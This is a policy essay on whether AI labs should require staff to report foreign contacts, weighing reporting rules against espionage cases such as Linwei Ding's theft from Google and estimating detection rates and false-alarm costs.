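Contact-reporting proposals usually concentrate on researchers and engineers, but executives also know secrets, and the recorder at OpenAI was in a room where they met. Whether to cover executives became a more pressing question in November 2026, when Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, resigned after reports about his personal conduct, including a reported relationship with a person suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence. The board reinstated him less than two weeks later and, citing input from the US government, said his return posed no national security risk, according to NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026).

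Huang disputes that the person is a Chinese asset. At a Senate hearing on 3 December he apologised for falling short of company standards, PBS News reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia, according to Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026), though lawmakers indicated their own investigation would continue. No public evidence establishes that anyone obtained Nvidia's secrets through the relationship.

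Even if Huang is entirely right, the dispute illustrates a problem with requiring staff to report only suspicious contacts. An executive who sincerely believes a partner is harmless would have nothing to report. A rule covering close foreign relationships would let someone else judge the risk.

A tiered reporting rule that counted only technical access could leave out senior executives. A chief executive may never touch the model weights but still know the release dates, the research strategy and what the company has told the government. Defence contractors avoid this gap because the senior manager of a company cleared for classified work normally needs a clearance too, and so has to follow SEAD 3's reporting rules. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group, argued in Marketplace's *AI labs are becoming espionage targets* (2026) that AI companies handle technology important to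 defence without the oversight that applies to pure defence contractors.

If a lab's rule covered its chief executive, the executive's reports would have to go to someone other than a security officer who works for them. An independent director could receive the reports, with help from an outside lawyer. Nvidia's board had government input when it assessed the risk, but a lab's board couldn't count on that for an ordinary report. Exempting executives, though, would be hard to defend to staff. An immigrant engineer who has to list her friends will reasonably ask why executives, who have the most to tell a foreign government, don't have to list theirs.

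### The argument over espionage warnings

Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal from OpenAI made the issue public in 2024. In an interview that June with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he had written in an internal memo that the company's security was inadequate against foreign theft, and had shared the memo with some board members after a serious security incident. He said OpenAI gave him a formal warning for going to the board, and that someone in human resources told him it was racist to worry about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party.

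OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner that April. By his account, the official reason was that he had leaked information by sharing a planning document with three outside researchers, but the company told him that it dismissed him rather than warning him again because of the memo. An OpenAI spokeswoman denied this, telling the *New York Times* that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure and that the company disagreed with his description of its security (Metz, 2024, *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets, Raising Fears That China Could, Too*). She added that OpenAI had dealt with the incident and told the board about it before he joined.

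Outsiders can't tell which account of the dismissal is right. OpenAI's poor recent assessments against RAND's scale make Aschenbrenner's view of the security weaknesses look stronger, but they don't show that China was recruiting his colleagues. His story is still worrying for any reporting scheme, because employees who think they'll get into trouble for raising a security problem are unlikely to volunteer an awkward fact about themselves.

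Gladstone AI, a firm that advises federal agencies, made similar complaints after interviewing insiders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other labs. Its chief executive, Jeremie Harris, told The Washington Times (2024) that staff took their laptops to a nearby Starbucks to work on AI. His brother and co-founder, Edouard, relayed a story about a lab security official who wasn't worried about Chinese theft because no comparable Chinese model had appeared. The brothers found this baffling, since China would have good reason to hide a stolen model.

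That inference was right, and working on sensitive models in a café is a poor idea. But the story about the security official reached the newspaper through at least two other people, and Gladstone didn't name the lab. Edouard Harris also said that American work was "being stolen on a routine basis", but he didn't offer a case that others could check. The State Department, which had coordinated with Gladstone on its investigation, said the assessment didn't explicitly represent the US government's views. Google DeepMind replied that it took security seriously. The year before, it had told House lawmakers that it was reconsidering how it published research because of how China might use the work.

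In October 2026, reports that labs had warned staff about seduction by foreign agents revived the argument. The technique is old, and a warning can help someone too embarrassed to ask for advice. But the way people describe the danger can direct suspicion at the wrong people. In a similar story a year earlier, James Mulvenon of the consultancy Pamir Consulting told *The Times* of London that he was receiving a great many LinkedIn requests from attractive young Chinese women. Strangers who send many polished requests may well be part of a campaign, but an employee who remembers only the description of the senders could start to suspect a colleague's girlfriend or the Chinese researcher at the next desk.

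That is the main objection to such warnings, and recent cases partly support it. Alfozan is Saudi, the man charged over Palantir is Russian, and Abouammo is American, so staff trained to watch for Chinese people would have been watching for the wrong people. But China accounts for most of the Justice Department's economic espionage prosecutions, and it has unusual power to pressure citizens whose families still live there. A lab that avoided the subject would fail the Chinese employees most at risk of coercion. A lab can explain that risk while telling staff to report behavior, such as asking about training methods or offering money for a private report, whatever the person's nationality.

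### Contact, hacking and theft without a recruiter

A foreign state can get at a lab's technology without befriending an employee. Metz reported that a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and took details about its technology from employees' discussions. OpenAI believed the hacker was a private individual, but a state could break in the same way. At the time of the July hearing, the White House and major AI companies were accusing Chinese firms of distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a better one. Distillation only requires access to a model the lab already offers to customers.

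Employees can also take secrets on their own initiative. Prosecutors built their case against Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI secrets, around files he copied himself. Reuters reported that a court partly overturned the conviction in August 2026. In a dispute that involved no foreign state, xAI accused a former researcher of stealing secrets to take to OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

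Foreign contact was central to several proven cases outside the AI labs. Sinovel was American Superconductor's largest customer when it recruited one of the company's employees. Abouammo, a Twitter employee, took money from Saudi Arabia. Xu Yanjun, the Chinese intelligence officer convicted over GE Aviation's engine technology, worked with a university that invited one of the company's engineers to China to give a talk. In the case of Alfozan, an OpenAI employee, prosecutors have described foreign contacts and secret recordings but have not publicly shown that anyone in Saudi Arabia asked him to record his employer.

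The known cases probably undercount recruitment by an unknown amount, because investigators are more likely to find copied files, bank transfers or a hidden recorder than a training method that someone described over dinner. Where public accounts describe how the recruiter made contact, it was through business, an invitation to speak, or an offer of work or money. None of those accounts describes an approach that began with a relative or an old friend, yet a rule covering every foreign relationship would mostly produce reports about relatives and old friends.

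## Which contacts a rule would cover

A contact-reporting rule has to tell employees which contacts to report. A lab could base this on the other person's nationality, employer or sponsor, on how close the relationship is, or on what the person asked or offered. Employees can comply only if they know the relevant fact, and in AI research they often don't know a stranger's citizenship or employer.

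### Four definitions

A nationality rule would require staff to report dealings with anyone who isn't a US citizen, or perhaps only with citizens of certain countries. It would cover a foreign intelligence officer from the first meeting if he disclosed that he was foreign, but it wouldn't cover an American he had paid to make the introduction.

Employees also seldom know each other's citizenship. According to figures that Just Security cites, 38% of researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 took their first degree in China, and 72% of China-educated AI researchers now work at US institutions. Some of them will have become US citizens, but a colleague can't politely ask. In practice people would guess from names and accents, so they would report Americans of Chinese descent and overlook a Russian who speaks perfect English. These guesses would also create legal risks for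 the lab.

SEAD 3's rule about bonds of affection or obligation is a closeness rule. Such a rule would cover a romance or friendship that a foreign intelligence service had patiently built, but not the hundreds of people an employee meets once. An employee knows how she feels about a friend, but there is rarely a clear date when a friendship becomes reportable.

Closeness rules can also be worded very broadly. The government's clearance questionnaire, according to ClearanceJobs, covers foreign nationals to whom an applicant is bound by "affection, influence, common interests, and/or obligation". Any two machine-learning researchers have interests in common. Sean Bigley, a former clearance lawyer who wrote the article, thought SEAD 3's separate phrase about exchanging personal information might cover paying a foreign shop by credit card or chatting about families on a cruise. He worried that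 so many reports would bury the few that mattered. DCSA's three-part test excludes most of these cases for contractors. But no closeness rule would cover a stranger who offers an employee $10,000 the first time they meet.

An affiliation rule would cover people who represent particular institutions, such as foreign governments, armed forces, companies on US restricted lists and state talent programmes. Staff wouldn't have to report most friends and relatives, and the lab could publish its list of institutions. But employees usually have to take the other person's word for where they work. *Protect Your Research* (2023), an Australian booklet on research security, warns that people who gather intelligence may hold genuine jobs as journalists or academics. A front company won't appear on a list until somebody exposes it. "Government" can also be a very broad category, since read literally it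 includes a cousin who works as a nurse in a British public hospital.

A conduct rule would be based on what the other person asked for or offered, as the suspicious-contact rule for cleared companies is. The US National Academies' form *Suspicious Encounter/Contact Reporting* (2022) similarly defines a suspicious encounter as one in which someone "illicitly attempts" to get sensitive information or access. The employee knows what the other person said because she was there. A conduct rule can also cover an American go-between or a commercial rival.

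She may still fail to notice a skilful question, and she has to guess at a motive to apply the word "illicitly". *Protect Your Research* says that an approach from a foreign power may at first look like ordinary networking. Its examples of suspicious approaches include unsolicited requests for an expert opinion and requests to work with foreign researchers on critical technology, both of which are routine for AI researchers. The Victorian Government's *Protocol for reporting suspicious contacts*, written for officials in the Australian state, gives more useful signs, such as someone who takes a strong interest in one aspect of an official's work and then introduces a second person with the same interest.

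The biggest gap in a conduct rule is the period before a contact asks for anything, because a recruiter may spend a year befriending an employee before making a request.

### The "substantive contacts" test

Just Security's plan for vetting foreign staff at AI labs borrows a test from US arms-export law that combines several of these definitions. The test is in section 126.18 of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules on exporting military goods and technical data. It applies to foreign companies and other bodies that already have permission to receive unclassified US defence technology and that employ people from other countries. For example, a French aerospace firm with this permission can give a Moroccan engineer access without separate US approval if he has a French security clearance. Otherwise, the firm has to screen him for "substantive contacts"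 with restricted countries and have him sign a non-disclosure agreement.

eCFR's *Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers* gives the current list of substantive contacts:

- regular travel to a restricted country;
- recent or continuing contact with its agents, brokers or nationals;
- continued demonstrated allegiance to it;
- business relationships with people from it;
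- a residence there;
- a salary or other continuing payment from it;
- any other act that indicates a risk of "diversion", meaning that the technology could reach someone who isn't authorised to have it.

Nationality alone does not bar anyone from access. But if an employee has substantive contacts with people from the most restricted countries, which include China, Iran and North Korea, the company must presume a risk of diversion unless the State Department decides otherwise. The company must also keep its screening records for five years and show them to US officials on request.

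The Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2011), the notice that introduced the test, gives the reasons for looking at conduct. Most of the companies and governments that commented disliked the earlier system, which required separate licensing for employees with other nationalities. They complained about the paperwork and conflicts with human rights law in their own countries.

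One commenter wanted to keep nationality or place of birth as the standard, and cited Chi Mak, Greg Chung and Noshir Gowadia, three engineers convicted in cases about passing military or aerospace technology to China. The department replied that all three were naturalised US citizens, so the change would not have affected their prosecutions, and that they would have failed the substantive contacts test. Their cases are a good argument against relying on citizenship. But they would have failed the contacts test only if someone had found out about their contacts, which they had strong reasons to hide.

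The test puts less weight on the employee's own nationality, but it still lists contact with "nationals" of a restricted country, so a Chinese-born engineer's calls home could count. The department told worried commenters that it did not intend to deny access over family contacts that posed no risk of diversion, though relatives who worked for a restricted government would get more scrutiny. Its guidance, *Implementation Considerations* (2011), adds that "mere contact" is not necessarily disqualifying, and that companies should consider how long a business contact has lasted, whether the business is genuine or a front, and what work a relative does.

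All this suits a company deciding whether to give someone access. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the State Department calls a substantive contact a "discretionary standard", which companies should first try to work out for themselves. A trained reviewer can apply such a standard, but it would be unfair to dismiss an employee for applying it wrongly.

Some of the 17 questions in the guidance's sample questionnaire have answers that any employee would know, such as whether she receives a foreign salary or holds a foreign government post. But another asks whether she has "fully and completely disclosed all contacts with foreign persons", and few AI researchers could truthfully answer yes. The sample non-disclosure agreement is a better model for a reporting duty. Employees who sign it promise to report any request to pass controlled or proprietary data to an unauthorized person, whatever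 that person's nationality.

### How detailed a working rule becomes

Sandia National Laboratories (2023), which designs parts of US nuclear weapons, publishes a list of everything its workforce must report. The version revised in June 2025 has 40 numbered items. Five concern foreign travel and 15 concern foreign interactions and activities, though some items apply only to people who hold or have applied for a clearance. Staff normally have two working days to report. SEAD 3 sets a looser deadline for foreign contacts, which must be reported only "as soon as possible", according to Jones's *The Exact Reporting Threshold for a Foreign Contact Under SEAD 3*.

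Sandia uses all four definitions. Its staff must report living with any foreign national for more than 30 days, whatever the relationship. They must report "substantive contact", which Sandia defines as an enduring personal or professional relationship with a foreign national that involves emotional bonds or substantial sharing of information. They must also report taking part in talent programmes run by China, Iran, North Korea or Russia, and any request from a foreign national that could be an attempt at elicitation.

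Sandia excludes family members from "substantive contact", but then adds a separate item for close relatives who move to a sensitive country, and staff have to check another website to see which countries are sensitive. Staff must also report attending online events with a foreign host, even free ones. That may be reasonable for a weapons laboratory, but at an AI lab the same rule would require a report every time a researcher watched an online seminar hosted by the University of Toronto.

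### One week at a conference

Suppose a researcher at a US lab spends a week at a conference in Vancouver. She is an Indian citizen and a US permanent resident. During the week she has five contacts:

- She meets her co-author, a Chinese citizen at a public university in Shanghai, to finish a paper that uses only public data. They have worked together for two years, and he doesn't ask about her lab's models.
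- A recruiter she doesn't know messages her about a senior job at an unnamed company and asks how much computing power her team uses.
- A consulting firm that she can't trace offers her $2,000 for an hour's call about trends in model training.
- She phones her parents, retired pharmacists in Pune.
- She has dinner with an old classmate, a US citizen who now works at a rival lab. He asks why her lab has delayed its next model, she laughs it off, and he changes the subject.

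In this example, the nationality rule covers everyone who isn't a US citizen, and the closeness rule covers foreign nationals who share the bonds described in SEAD 3 with the employee. The affiliation rule counts public universities as part of the state. The conduct rule covers requests for unpublished information and offers of paid outside work.

| Contact | Nationality | Closeness | Affiliation | Conduct |
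|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-author in Shanghai | Report | No | Report | No |
| Recruiter's message | Unknown | No | Unknown | Report |
| Consulting offer | Unknown | No | Unknown | Report |
| Call to parents | Report | Report | No | No |
| Dinner with classmate | No | No | No | Report |
| **Number of reports** | **2** | **1** | **1** | **3** |

The recruiter and the consulting firm look most like the approaches intelligence services are known to make, and only the conduct rule requires a report about either. Sandia's definition of substantive contact would also require one report, but about the co-author, because the definition excludes her parents and includes long research partnerships.

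Two reports is also unrealistically low for the nationality rule. If she chatted with 40 other people at posters and lunches, and half of them were foreign nationals, she would have to file 22 reports, assuming she somehow knew everyone's citizenship. If the rule covered only Chinese citizens, she wouldn't have to report her parents or most of the strangers, but the rule still wouldn't cover the recruiter or the consulting firm.

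The conduct rule would produce three reports, and only the one about the classmate's question is doubtful. Friends at rival labs often ask each other such questions, and a security team wouldn't want a report on every dinner conversation. But information can leak to competitors the same way it can leak to governments, so a rule shouldn't exempt friends altogether.

### Collaborators, reviewers and strangers online

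AI researchers often work with people whose legal names they don't know, such as open-source contributors who may be known only by a username. In 2024 a programmer discovered a back door in xz, a widely used compression tool. A contributor called Jia Tan had put it there after spending more than two years earning the maintainer's trust. The maintainer could not have reported Jia Tan's nationality or employer, but there was some suspicious conduct to report. Other accounts had complained about slow progress and pressed him to share control of the project. A rule based on conduct therefore needs to cover requests for access as well as requests for information.

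A company worried about false identities, as Anthropic is, can at least ask job applicants for documents, but a researcher reviewing a stranger's code has much less evidence of who that person is.

Peer review usually hides reviewers' names from authors, and many AI conferences also hide authors' names from reviewers. A reviewer may properly ask for code or for the amount of computing power an experiment used. If the conduct rule covered every request for unpublished information, one paper could lead to several reports.

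Under Victoria's protocol, officials don't have to report a contact made in an official meeting if there is a formal record of the discussion, but they should report anyone who then tries to meet them socially. A lab could similarly treat a conference's reviewing system or a public code repository as the formal record. An employee would then report a reviewer only if the reviewer wrote to her privately and asked for more.

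Joint research needs a different exemption, because the lab has agreed to share unpublished work with outside co-authors. The lab could approve each project once and list what its researchers may share, and they would then report only requests for anything else. Labs with offices abroad would also have to exempt ordinary dealings between colleagues. DCSA has a similar exemption for contractors in multinational groups. The contractors' staff report foreign colleagues only if the relationship becomes close.

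Online contacts are too numerous to report one by one. Some intelligence agencies require staff to report even passive social media connections with foreign nationals, a requirement Bigley called "arguably overkill", though at least clear. Applying it to a well-known AI researcher with 20,000 followers would be absurd. DCSA's test for exchanges of personal information avoids the problem by excluding people whose name and nationality the employee doesn't know. That is fair to employees, but it also excludes a pseudonymous stranger who has been chatting with an employee for months. If the stranger asks about the lab's secrets, the employee should report it without having to find out who he is.

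### A short rule

The rule that would handle these cases best starts from conduct and uses affiliation mainly where there is an offer of money or work. It could read:

> Tell the security team as soon as you can if anyone, of any nationality, (1) asks for unpublished information about our work or for access to our systems, and offers something in return, keeps asking after you decline, or gets what they asked for; (2) offers you money, consulting work, a gift or a trip without saying who is paying; (3) offers you a job or any other benefit on behalf of a foreign government or a company it controls; or (4) threatens or pressures you or your family, or asks you to hide a contact from us. Tell us before you accept any outside post, payment or research grant. You don't have to report requests made through a peer-review system, a public code repository or a project we have approved. You also don't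 have to report relatives, friends, colleagues or online contacts unless something on this list happens. You never have to find out who a stranger is.

Under this rule, the employee would report two contacts from the conference week, the recruiter and the consulting firm. The recruiter's message counts because it combines a question about unpublished work with the prospect of a job. The employee doesn't have to report the dinner, because the classmate asked only once and got nothing. The rule would also have covered the Saudi payments to Abouammo at Twitter, and probably the royal's approach to Alfozan.

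A lab with a tiered duty could also require executives and staff with the most sensitive access to report a close relationship with anyone they know to work for a foreign government. That would include a partner who is a diplomat, but not one whose ties to a government are disputed, as in Jensen Huang's case.

The rule will still produce some pointless reports. AI researchers get many offers from expert networks, which connect investors with specialists for paid calls and often don't name the client. Staff could forward these offers to the security team with one click, but someone would still have to sort them.

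Its omissions are more serious. If the co-author in Shanghai passed everything he learned about the researcher to a ministry, she would have nothing to report, because he never asked her for anything improper. A skilled collector might get information from her without her noticing. If officials in her home country pressured her parents and her parents didn't tell her, she couldn't report that either.

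The rule also misses a recruiter who spends a year becoming her friend before he asks for anything. The lab might hear about him sooner if staff had to report every close foreign relationship. In the conference week, that change would add one report, about her parents.

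## Whether a duty can expose insiders who stay silent

Whichever contacts a rule covers, an employee who has agreed to pass secrets to a foreign state will not report the person she passes them to. Opponents of reporting duties are right about that, but a duty might still help to expose her in other ways:

- Employees who turned the same recruiter down report him.
- Colleagues notice something odd and tell the security team.
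- The lab learns of a hidden tie from another source, and can act at once because the employee concealed it.
- An employee who is still undecided breaks off the contact, because she knows that keeping it secret could cost her her job.

A lab could get some of this without requiring employees to report contacts, for example by forbidding secret outside jobs or inviting tips from colleagues. It therefore helps to look at what has exposed people who stole from technology companies.

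### Linwei Ding at Google

Ding's case has the fullest public record. Google hired him in 2019 to work on software for its AI data centres. According to The Wire China, which followed his trial, a recruiter in China began messaging him in August 2020 and later introduced him to six companies. In May 2022 he had a video call with the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up, and began copying Google's files to a personal account. In June Rongshu offered him a job as chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan (about $14,800) a month, and he accepted.

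He left Rongshu in April 2023 and founded a company, Zhisuan, to build software that makes thousands of AI chips work as one supercomputer. That November, while still working at Google, he pitched Zhisuan to investors on a stage in Beijing. He proposed on one slide to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform for use in China.

Google already had rules against much of this. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) states that every employee agreed not to take outside work directly related to Google's business. Google also told staff to report remote work from abroad, and automatically limited network access for employees travelling to China. The indictment mentions no general duty to report foreign contacts. It alleges that Ding never told Google about either company, and the evidence at trial supported this. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China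 Espionage Trial* (2026) reported that his lawyers told the jury that prosecutors and Google were trying to turn employee rules into criminal laws.

Google nearly caught Ding in early December 2023, when its security team noticed that he had uploaded 66 files to a personal account. Some of them contained information about employees, so the team suspected that he was about to change jobs and poach colleagues. An investigator, Bradley Fuller, asked him on a video call whether he had another job or was looking for one. Ding, who was in China at the time, said no to both. He signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files, and Fuller closed the case.

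Ding had also given his badge to his intern, who swiped it at the office so that he would seem to be there. The indictment describes a system that should have alerted Google when an employee's badge and laptop were in different places, but nobody acted on the mismatch.

Google found out at the end of December because someone outside the company told it about the presentation in Beijing. Security staff suspended his access within an hour, then searched his network history and discovered the earlier uploads, 19 months after the first one. Prosecutors put the total at 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The FBI searched his house on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

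In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August. He ruled that the evidence did not show Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, and saw no sign that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with that government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

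The theft convictions stand. Miller (2026) reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* that Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison less one day, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Ding is appealing, and in October the State Department sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The court found that he stole secrets for his own company and that the government did not prove he was a spy.

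### What a duty would have changed

A reporting duty would probably not have made Ding disclose anything. He lied when an investigator asked him directly, and prosecutors said he had also set up an email account in the name of a Google vice-president to give himself a reference.

Google also did not need a new rule to act. The employee's agreement already forbade related outside work, and the company cut off his access as soon as it heard about the presentation. In this case, a duty to report would have given it a second ground for doing so.

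Google could have checked Ding's answer. The investment firm that hosted the Beijing event published a biography describing him as Zhisuan's founder the day after he spoke there, about two weeks before Fuller asked whether he had another job. A search for his name in Chinese might have found it. Asking employees about outside posts is much more useful if someone checks some of the answers, at least when another warning sign has appeared.

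The short conduct-based rule set out above would not have required Ding to report the recruiter who first messaged him 21 months before his first upload, because a private company's ordinary job offer doesn't trigger it. A supporter of reporting might argue that if Ding had mentioned the recruiter in 2020, a manager could have talked to him about what he wanted from his career. But engineers hear from recruiters constantly and usually have good reasons not to tell their employer. The rule would have required Ding to disclose the Rongshu post before accepting it in June 2022, but by then he had begun copying files, and he uploaded nearly 600 in the first three months.

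His intern knew he was away and might have reported him. She testified that he hadn't told her he was raising money for a start-up, and that staff often swiped badges for one another after Google began requiring office attendance. A duty to report foreign contacts would not have covered what she knew, and a clear ban on lending badges might have worked better.

### Apple, xAI, Intel and GE

Lyons told the Senate that Apple's self-driving car programme suffered three major Chinese theft cases. Each came to light in a different way.

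Xiaolang Zhang, who pleaded guilty in 2022, told his supervisor in 2018 that he was leaving to join a Chinese electric-car company. The supervisor thought he was evasive and called security, who found a surge in his network activity and video of him carrying equipment out of a laboratory. In the second case, the FBI alleged that a colleague saw an engineer taking photographs in a restricted work area and reported him. Apple then found confidential files on the engineer's personal computer and learned that he had applied to a Chinese competitor.

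According to a 2023 indictment, the third engineer accepted a job with the US subsidiary of a Chinese self-driving company and waited more than four months to tell Apple he was leaving. After he left, Apple reviewed its access logs and saw that he had opened large amounts of sensitive material in his last days at the company. He flew to China on the night agents searched his home, so no court has tested the charges.

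These prosecutions relied on confidentiality obligations, and none depended on a duty to report a foreign contact or a job offer. The third case comes closest to an undisclosed affiliation, but it involved a signed offer for a future job rather than a secret second salary. People commonly keep quiet about a new job until they give notice, so a lab that treated this silence as concealment would have grounds to punish many employees who stole nothing.

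Two civil suits from 2025 involve no foreign state. In one, xAI alleged that an engineer copied its secrets before moving to OpenAI, and said it discovered this in a routine review of security logs. In the other, Intel alleged that its software stopped a departing engineer from copying files to an external drive, but that he used another device to take about 18,000 files a few days later.

The case of the GE Aviation engineer is more useful on recruitment, because a Chinese intelligence officer really was behind the approach. The engineer flew to China in 2017 to give a talk at a university and, according to later press accounts, didn't tell GE. The FBI found out and questioned him that November. He agreed to cooperate, and agents used his contact with the officer, Xu Yanjun, to lure Xu to Belgium, where police arrested him.

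This case is the best example here for supporters of a duty. An employee who complied with a rule to report invitations from foreign institutions would have told GE about the talk months before the FBI intervened. The hidden trip also gave the engineer a strong reason to cooperate once the FBI knew about it. But he didn't tell GE about the talk even though he had an obvious reason to ask permission before discussing its field abroad, so he might have ignored a reporting rule too. The FBI, which has sources that a lab lacks, discovered the trip.

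A weakness of all these examples is that they include only people who were caught. Lyons says the Justice Department brings ten to twenty economic espionage cases a year, compared with thousands of incidents. He doesn't give a source for the thousands, but companies have reasons to keep thefts quiet. The people who get caught may also be unusually careless. Chhabria described Ding's theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, and Google still took 19 months to find it.

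### Research on how insiders are caught

Larger studies are scarce. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), a paper on what personnel security can teach people who worry about misbehaving AI systems, observes that many established practices in the field rest on limited evidence. It also reports that most known insiders joined their organisation without hostile intentions and turned later. If that holds for AI labs, vetting at hiring will miss most insiders, and there will be a period when a still-loyal employee could be deterred or ask for help.

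Court cases can't show how often a reporting rule deters someone, because an employee who breaks off contact with a recruiter never appears in one. But deterrence requires some chance of discovery. If a lab never checks what its staff report, an undecided employee who hides a contact risks very little, however severe the official penalty.

A 2002 Defense Department study by Katherine Herbig and Martin Wiskoff examined 150 Americans who had spied or tried to spy since 1947. Well over half had volunteered, so there was no recruiter for a colleague to report. The people studied mostly had access to government secrets during the Cold War, and AI researchers with valuable skills may attract more unsolicited offers. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that espionage begins with an approach from a recruiter.

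Studies of fraud suggest that people are often better than machines at noticing a dishonest insider. Tips exposed 43% of the 1,921 cases that the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners analysed for its 2024 report, over three times as many as any other method. More than half of the tips came from employees. A 2004 study by the US Secret Service and Carnegie Mellon University examined 23 insider incidents at banks and similar firms between 1996 and 2002. People with no security role detected 61% of them, and investigators then usually used system logs to identify the culprit.

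Fraud is easier to notice than copying, because money goes missing and customers complain, whereas a company still has its file after someone copies it. These tips were also about other people's conduct, so they support a good channel for reporting colleagues' behaviour more than a duty to list one's own friends.

In a 2003 study for the Defense Department, Suzanne Wood and Joanne Marshall-Mies found that even cleared staff rarely reported one another, although the rules required it. They interviewed dozens of security managers and held focus groups with supervisors and co-workers. People were more willing to report behaviour with an obvious link to security than a colleague's drinking or debts. A lab would probably get more reports by naming a few clearly relevant acts, such as photographing screens or lending a badge, than by asking staff to watch each other's private lives.

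There seems to be no published study that measures what share of reportable foreign contacts clearance holders report, or that compares detection with and without a reporting duty. Estimates of what a duty would catch therefore rest on assumptions.

### When reports reveal a campaign

Suppose a front company approaches 20 employees and each has a 10% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that nobody reports is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so the lab has an 88% chance of hearing from at least one person. The same calculation gives very different results for smaller campaigns:

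| Employees approached | Chance of at least one report | Chance of at least two reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0% |
| 5 | 41% | 8% |
| 20 | 88% | 61% |
| 50 | 99% | 97% |

The second column of percentages may matter more, because a pattern takes at least two reports.

The best answer to the objection that spies don't report is that other employees who got the same offer may. If one of the 20 employees accepts the offer and says nothing, the chance that the lab receives at least one report falls only from 88% to 86%. The lab would not learn from a report who had accepted, but it would learn the front company's name. It could then search its own email for the front company's address and ask other staff whether they had heard from it.

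Pooling reports doesn't help if a recruiter concentrates on one researcher. The lab then has a 10% chance of hearing about him if she is loyal, and almost none if she agrees to help him. A similar problem arises if he tailors his approach to each of 20 people. The lab might receive two reports, one about a conference in Singapore and another about a consulting call from London, and never connect them.

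Assuming that employees report independently also overstates the chance of detection, since colleagues often overlook the same approaches. Suppose half of all campaigns are clumsy enough that each target has a 20% chance of reporting, and the other half are so skilful that nobody notices anything. The average reporting rate is still 10%, but the chance that the lab hears about a campaign with 20 targets drops from 88% to about 49%, and it hears only about the clumsy ones.

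A duty improves these odds only as far as it raises the reporting rate. Doubling that rate from 10% to 20% would help most against mid-sized campaigns. With five targets, the chance of at least one report would rise from 41% to 67%. A campaign with 20 targets is fairly easy to detect even under a voluntary scheme, and the chance would rise from 88% to 99%. For a single target, it would rise only from 10% to 20%, so that person would remain hard to protect if reporting were compulsory.

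### False alarms

The reports also have to be few enough for someone to recognise the important ones. Suppose a lab's 4,000 employees each file ten reports a year under a broad rule, and only 20 of those 40,000 reports, or one in 2,000, describe real approaches. At 20 minutes per report, reading them all would take more than 13,000 hours a year, or seven to eight full-time officers.

Even good officers would flag mostly harmless contacts. If they correctly flagged 90% of the real approaches and wrongly flagged just 1% of the harmless contacts, they would pick out 18 real approaches and about 400 harmless contacts, so roughly 96% of the flagged reports would be about innocent contacts. Following them up would mean questioning hundreds of employees about friends and relatives, and many of those employees would file shorter reports the next year.

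A narrower rule could serve the lab better even if it missed some approaches. Suppose a rule based on conduct brought in 2,000 reports a year, including 15 of the 20 real approaches. With the same accuracy, the officers would flag 13 or 14 real approaches and about 20 harmless contacts, so around two in five flagged reports would be real. The lab would find four or five fewer approaches than under the broad rule, but it could investigate every flagged report properly, and one officer could read all 2,000 reports in less than half a year. All these numbers are invented. The advantage depends on the narrower rule cutting reports of harmless contacts by a much larger share than reports of real approaches, which is plausible if most of the reports it removes concern relatives and old friends.

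If the lab keeps reports that look harmless, software can match company names, email addresses and phone numbers across them without anyone rereading them. This can link reports about a front company that reuses its details, but not reports about a recruiter who changes them each time.

### Logs and limits on downloads

Security staff at a lab can also monitor what employees do with files, which doesn't depend on anyone's honesty. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide to the risk reports that new laws require of AI developers, divides the insider threat into means, motive and opportunity. It recommends that labs tell regulators about vetting and past security violations as evidence of motive, and about logging, access limits and the number of people at each access level as evidence of opportunity. Contact reports bear on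 motive, which is harder to observe. The guide recommends sending these details to regulators confidentially, because publishing a lab's defences could help a malicious insider.

None of the cases above began with an employee's report of a foreign contact, whereas log reviews uncovered the alleged thefts by the third Apple engineer and the former xAI engineer. People raised concerns about Ding and the other two Apple engineers, and logs then gave investigators much of the evidence against Ding and Zhang. This comparison somewhat favors logs, though, because a theft carried out only through conversation would be unlikely to reach court.

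Logs also produce false alarms. Google's security staff testified that one system records about 3 trillion data points a day on employees' activity and another records six million uploads and downloads. Ding pasted text and screenshots into Apple's Notes app and converted the notes to PDFs, which removed the author names and folder labels that Google's software used to recognise confidential material. When the software did flag some of his uploads, the team misunderstood why he had made them and believed his explanation.

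Blocking an action is simpler than spotting it among millions of others. If Google had stopped work laptops from uploading any file to a personal account, Ding's method would have failed whatever labels he removed. He might have photographed his screen instead, as one of the Apple engineers allegedly did, but photographing 14,000 pages would have been slow and conspicuous. A partial block is weaker, and Intel alleges that its engineer got around one by switching devices. A lab that blocked uploads would also get complaints from honest staff who wanted to send ordinary documents home.

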